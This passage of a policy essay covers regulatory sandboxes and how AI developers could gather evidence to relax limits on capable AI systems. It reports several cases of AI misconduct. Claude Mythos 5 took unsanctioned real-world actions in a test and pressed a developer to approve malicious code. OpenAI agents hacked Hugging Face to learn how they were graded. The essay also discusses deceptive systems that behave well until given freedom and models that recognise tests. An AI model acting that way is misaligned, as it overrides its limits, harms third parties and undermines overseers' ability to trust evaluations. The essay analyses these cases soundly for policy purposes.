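Some harms occur only when many people use a product. If an automated adviser tells 500 customers to sell the same fund, the price will hardly move, but it could collapse if five million get the same advice. Because the FCA limits the scale of tests to protect the financial system, the tests cannot reveal this kind of danger. Simulations can help, and the FCA now has a separate "digital sandbox" where firms can try products on data without real customers. But a simulation's accuracy depends on its designers' assumptions about how people and markets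 will react.

### Coaching and the appearance of approval

A regulator that helps a firm develop its product may become reluctant to find fault with it. FCA case officers help firms design their tests. The FCA's first-year report also counted investment in the firms and their progress toward launch as "indicators of success", which gives the regulator a reason to want them to do well.

Critics disagree about the risks of sandboxes. As Cornelli and colleagues recount, Hester Peirce of the US Securities and Exchange Commission worried that regulators would act as gatekeepers and slow innovation. A *Financial Times* article raised a different concern, that sandboxes could harm consumers and give participants an unfair advantage over other firms.

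Neither the funding studies nor the FCA's evaluations measure whether coaching made the regulator more lenient. A researcher could look for this by comparing later complaints and penalties at participating firms with those at similar firms that never took part. The FCA's main safeguard is to divide the decisions. A senior panel admits firms, and a firm that needs a license must apply separately to the authorizations department. But the panel and the department are both part of the FCA, so an outside evaluator would be a stronger check.

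Participation can also look like official approval. Deloitte (2018) lists greater credibility in the market among firms' top reasons for applying. Cornelli and colleagues describe admission as a "stamp of approval" for investors, and their results support this. Funding rose in the first quarter after entry, before a six-month test could have finished, so investors were responding at least partly to the FCA's decision to admit the firm.

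The FCA tries to prevent this impression. Its *Regulatory sandbox application guide* tells applicants that the FCA cannot endorse their business, and the FCA's current instructions discourage firms from applying just to get an endorsement. These warnings reach applicants, but customers and investors may never see them. It would help if the FCA published what each firm tested and found, including failures.

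The AI Act links sandbox testing more closely to approval. A firm can use its exit report as evidence that its system complies with the Act, and the bodies that check compliance must take the report positively into account. This gives firms a good reason to join, but it also makes it more important for authorities to report problems in products they helped develop.

### Exemptions that outlast the test

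A temporary exemption can become permanent if the firm grows dependent on it and the regulator keeps renewing it. The FCA's design makes this difficult because a no-enforcement letter expires when the test ends, and a restricted license stays restricted until the firm successfully applies for a full one.

Seven of the first 118 participants in the FCA's sandbox entered it more than once. Amplifi took part in 2022–23 and was admitted again in 2026. A second test may be reasonable if the product has changed or the first test left a question open, so these cases are not evidence of abuse. But a regulator should require a new question each time. Otherwise, the sandbox becomes a way to avoid the ordinary rules.

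Individual exemptions can also keep a mistaken rule in force for everyone else. A firm with its own waiver no longer needs the general rule to change, and may prefer that its competitors remain bound by it. The regulator can satisfy the most persistent firms without reforming the rule. An expiry date on the waiver does not solve this, because the old rule applies again when the waiver ends. A better design would require the regulator to decide at that point whether to change the rule for every firm, and to publish its reasons if it keeps the rule.

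## Limits on advanced AI and the evidence for relaxing them

AI developers limit what their most capable systems may do without human approval. Unlike the lender that turned away job-changers, a developer sees plenty of outcomes, because the system completes many tasks under the limit. But those outcomes may be weak evidence of what the system would do with more freedom.

### Why a clean record may prove nothing

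A borrower who plans to disappear with a large loan has good reason to repay a few small ones first. An honest borrower repays them too, so a lender that has made only small loans can't use its records to tell the two apart.

Under Bayes' rule, a developer updates the odds that a system is trustworthy by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the system is trustworthy divided by the probability of the same evidence if it is not. If trustworthy and untrustworthy systems would behave equally well under the limit, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay the same however many tasks the system completes. Harrison and colleagues' seller had the same problem at a price of 1, where both demand formulas predicted the same sales.

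A good record rules out some bad systems. Suppose a developer thinks a new system has an 80 percent chance of being trustworthy, a 15 percent chance of being careless and a 5 percent chance of being deceptive. A careless system makes a serious error in one task in 1,000, while a deceptive one behaves perfectly until it has more freedom and then misuses that freedom.

After 10,000 tasks without a serious error, the developer can practically rule out carelessness, because a careless system had only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of such a record. The probability that the system is trustworthy rises to 94 percent, but the probability that it is deceptive also rises, from 5 to 5.9 percent, because the odds of trustworthy to deceptive are still 16 to 1. Another million tasks without a serious error would not change either probability.

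A ratio slightly above 1 can compound over many tasks if it applies separately to each one. If a deceptive system slipped once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 clean tasks would multiply the odds by only 1.1, but a million would multiply them by about 22,000. The argument that no record helps therefore applies only to systems that never slip under the limit. The estimate of how likely such systems are depends on the developer's prior, because behavior under the limit provides no evidence about it.

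### Counting rare failures

Even a system with no hidden aims may fail occasionally, and showing that it rarely does takes a lot of data. If it fails with probability *p* on each task, the chance of *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, and smaller when *p* is higher. So *n* tasks without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

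A developer therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, or about 474,000 trials if one of them fails. Even then, a system that took a million consequential actions a day could fail up to ten times a day.

The trials also have to be relevant. If a failure can happen only when the system handles something valuable, and only one task in 1,000 involves that, the developer needs 300 million ordinary tasks. If overseers notice only half of all failures, the developer needs twice as many. Trials should be independent too. Giving the same request to a thousand copies of a model is closer to running one trial than a thousand.

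Developers also keep replacing their models. At 1,000 relevant trials a day, 300,000 trials take about ten months. If a developer replaces its model after three months, it has 90,000 trials of the old one and can show only that the old model's rate is below 1 in 30,000. To apply this record to the new model, the developer has to assume that the two models behave similarly, much as SafeOpt's users have to assume a slope bound.

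People who study catastrophic risk disagree about how much rare failures matter. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), Rohan Subramani estimates about a 90 percent chance that current systems do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, but believes that misbehavior on the rest could create a risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals, though rare lapses make that outcome more likely. Subramani's view implies that developers need far more trials. More trials may not help if Cotton-Barratt is right, because a system with a consistent hidden goal could pass all of them.

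### Plans to widen autonomy as trust grows

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published its intention to relax some limits over time. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its models to behave. If Claude discovers during a task that its client is running a massive financial fraud, Anthropic wants it to raise concerns or decline to continue, and to avoid more drastic action. Anthropic wants this because Claude often lacks context, cannot always check what it is told, may be the target of a deception, and could repeat the same error across many conversations.

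Anthropic presents the current limits as a stage and writes that autonomy "will be extended as infrastructure and research let us trust Claude" in more situations. It also expects its requirements for safe behavior to become less restrictive as alignment and interpretability research mature. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and interpretability research studies what happens inside them.

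Anthropic ties relaxing its limits on Claude to research, so it does not need a record of independent action that those limits prevent Claude from building. This avoids the third condition for a lock. But these passages set no threshold, so an outsider cannot tell which research result would be enough.

Some evidence will also be missing, because if Claude never acts alone on suspected fraud, nobody sees how often it would have been right. A developer could recover some of that evidence by recording what the model would have recommended and comparing it with what investigators later found. One firm in the FCA's sandbox did something similar by having advisers check its automated advice before customers acted on it. However, a good recommendation does not show that the model would act well if it had the power to carry it out.

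An outside review in October 2026 suggests that a good safety record may be weak evidence of trustworthiness. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assessed the company's argument without testing the models.

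A system that is unable to cause a catastrophe will not cause one, whether or not it is trustworthy. The absence of catastrophes is then no evidence of trustworthiness (its likelihood ratio is 1) and gives no assurance about a more capable successor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers a different danger, that AI will speed up its own development. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

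Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from the models' good behavior, and also from experience with earlier models, training processes that Anthropic designed to be adversarial, and the way it trained the current models. The limitations it lists include that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, that they may have stronger hidden capabilities, and that their behavior could change suddenly with scale.

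### Looking inside the system

Two systems that behave alike may still differ internally, so interpretability could provide evidence while the limit stays in place. Suppose an internal test flags 80 percent of deceptive systems and wrongly flags 10 percent of trustworthy ones. A trustworthy system would then be 4.5 times as likely to pass as a deceptive one (90 percent versus 20 percent). One pass would raise the developer's odds that a system is trustworthy from 16:1 to 72:1, which good behavior on ten million tasks could not do. Repeating the test would add little if it missed the same systems every time.

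Those percentages are invented. Nobody knows the real ones because researchers have no collection of naturally deceptive systems to measure, though they can build substitutes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This supports looking beyond behavior, but the study tested only one model, and a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

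### Tests in simulated settings

In a simulation, researchers can give a system freedom that would be too dangerous in reality. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

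The test was informative because it removed some limits, but outsiders bore part of the risk. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. This is a sensible precaution, but the tests will show less about how models behave on the real internet, unless a simulated one is a good enough substitute. Rare behavior is also easy to miss in a small number of runs. Behavior that appears in a fifth of runs is almost certain to show up in 43 runs, but behavior that appears in one run in 1,000 would have a 96 percent chance of going unseen.

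Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. The two explanations have very different implications for relaxing a limit. Suppose an untrustworthy model misbehaves in 20 percent of the runs it believes are real, and never in those it recognizes as tests. A trustworthy model never misbehaves. The value of 43 clean runs then depends on how often an untrustworthy model would recognize them:

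| Share of runs the model recognizes as tests | Likelihood ratio of 43 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 14,700 |
| 50% | 93 |
| 95% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 1 |

These figures assume that the model recognizes each run independently. If all the runs share a telltale feature, it may recognize all of them or none. If the chance that it recognizes them all is 50 percent, the ratio is only about 2, however many runs the researchers add.

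Well before 2026, models could often recognize when they were being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time. People did better, at about 92 percent, but newer models are more capable. Researchers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real tasks, but they then need a way to check whether the model mistook the test for real use.

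### Staged release

A developer can also relax a limit in stages and observe the effects of each one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people might misuse. It released four increasingly large versions over nine months, and published the largest after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Staging worked well there because OpenAI could learn from any misuse by early users what later users might do.

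Staged release gives less warning about a system that is waiting for a better opportunity than about a careless one. Suppose a developer lets an AI system spend $100 without approval, then $1,000, then $10,000 and finally $1 million. A careless system will probably lose money at an early stage, when the loss is small. A system that would steal only if it could take $1 million passes the first three stages exactly as an honest one would. Like SafeOpt, staged release assumes that outcomes change gradually from one step to the next, and a system that chooses when to misbehave can violate that assumption.

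Relaxing limits in stages still reduces the damage from systems that misbehave early, provided the developer can return to the previous stage. The developer can lower a spending limit again, but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Would a pause stop the learning?

A general pause on building stronger AI would be a much broader limit. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The AI researcher Nora Belrose replied later that year that a pause would make AI more dangerous, partly because it would block the evidence that safety research needs.

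Belrose argued that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers have to see how it fails, correct it and try again. During a pause, they could work only with models no stronger than GPT-4, which in Belrose's view developers could already align fairly well. Belrose compared this with the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose systems to study and relied mostly on theory. Belrose thought they had achieved little and had adopted several misleading ideas that experiments might have corrected.

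A pause could also make later learning harder. Belrose assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years. If a government then lifted the pause all at once, developers could build far stronger systems almost immediately, with less time to find and fix problems along the way. Lifting it gradually would reduce the jump, but Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this. Belrose also expected research to move to countries with looser rules, or underground.

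Supporters of a pause can answer that much safety research does not require stronger models. Researchers still cannot explain most of what happens inside existing models, so they could work for years on interpretability, better tests and security. A pause would delay only what they cannot learn from existing models. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much researchers can still learn from those models, and the answer can change as models improve.

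Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now supports a slowdown in AI development because current models are useful for studying alignment risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei compares studying alignment risks in those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic sells these models and so has a commercial reason to prefer a slowdown to a halt, but that does not affect whether the models are worth studying.

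Stronger models may also be useful as researchers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe, and that automated alignment research helps a lot. This favors slowing down when models are good enough to do such research but not yet too dangerous to use for it. It is uncertain whether that period exists and how long it will last.

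### Conditional pauses and a ban on superintelligence

A conditional pause takes effect only if a model reaches a specified level of danger before its developer has adequate safeguards. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended responsible scaling policies, which are company policies of this kind, partly because they state what a developer must do before it can resume. Researchers can keep learning from models below the threshold, and if a pause begins, they know what evidence they need to end it.

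But somebody has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's finding about the July models shows that this judgment can be uncertain even for evaluators with extensive access. A developer that wants to continue also has an incentive to interpret uncertain evidence in its own favor.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. It would be self-locking if scientists could reach that consensus only by observing a superintelligence, but not if they could reach it through theory and experiments on weaker systems, which the ban would allow.

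Supporters of a ban on superintelligence might accept that the ban would block the evidence needed to lift it. If the first superintelligence could cause irreversible harm, the theorems about irreversible actions give no reason to test it just to find out. The supporters' case then depends on how likely that harm is and whether a ban could work worldwide.

The proposals differ in what they would let researchers study:

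| Proposal | What it restricts | When it would relax | What researchers could study meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training systems stronger than GPT-4 | After at least six months | GPT-4 and weaker models |
| Conditional pause | Models past a danger threshold | When safeguards are adequate | Models below the threshold |
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | With scientific consensus and public support | All weaker AI |
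| Amodei's "pacing" | The speed of progress | As safety work catches up | Current models, then gradually stronger ones |

### Positions in late 2026

The dispute became more urgent in the summer of 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, many of whom see such incidents mainly as an alignment crisis. The diagnosis affects the case for a pause. If poor security was the main cause, companies can test better security on the models they already have, but if the models' aims were the cause, more capable models with similar aims could do much more harm.

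Amodei called for slower progress in September. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that leaders of some of the other largest AI companies had joined him. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026).

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

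In November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei instead proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace overall. Unlike a fixed pause, this plan lets researchers study each new generation of models. But it also commits society to building the next generation eventually, and its safety depends on someone being able to tell when the research has caught up.

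### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide on such laws before they know how large the risks are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench measures that prove useless or harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is more severe for AI than for most technologies because capabilities change faster than researchers can study them. If scientists took two years to document a danger and a legislature took two more to respond, the law would address models that developers had already replaced several times.

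*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding evidence before regulating AI can prevent that evidence from appearing. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and decide what to publish. Some harms are easier to measure than others, so a high standard of proof makes regulators more likely to act on familiar harms and neglect new or diffuse ones. The paper compares such demands to those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled.

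They recommend that governments first adopt rules that produce evidence, and list fifteen goals for such rules. Governments could, for example, require companies to document their models, assess risks and report incidents, and could protect employees who disclose dangers. These measures ease the dilemma because they restrict little of what companies may build, so they do less harm if the risks turn out to be small. They do not remove it, because reporting burdens companies, especially small ones, and some dangers may arrive before the reports reveal them.

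### How a permissive policy can lock

A permissive policy can therefore also block the evidence against it. Suppose a government refuses to regulate AI until it sees proof of serious danger, but does not require companies to disclose incidents. The policy then limits what the government sees, and the government won't revise the policy without the missing evidence. If no journalist, researcher or foreign regulator supplies that evidence, all three conditions for a lock hold, even though the policy forbids nothing.

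Even the developer may not know what is happening in its own training runs. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. The attack exposed the problem because it harmed another company, but the first visible harm from a more capable system might be one that people cannot recover from.

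Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing evidence, depending on the terms of their access. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review, though it removed nothing. For the November review, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but METR received extensive non-public data and could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify. It is hard to tell, for instance, whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment tests. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Otherwise, outside scientists would have to trust the evaluators' judgment about whether a limit is too strict or too loose.
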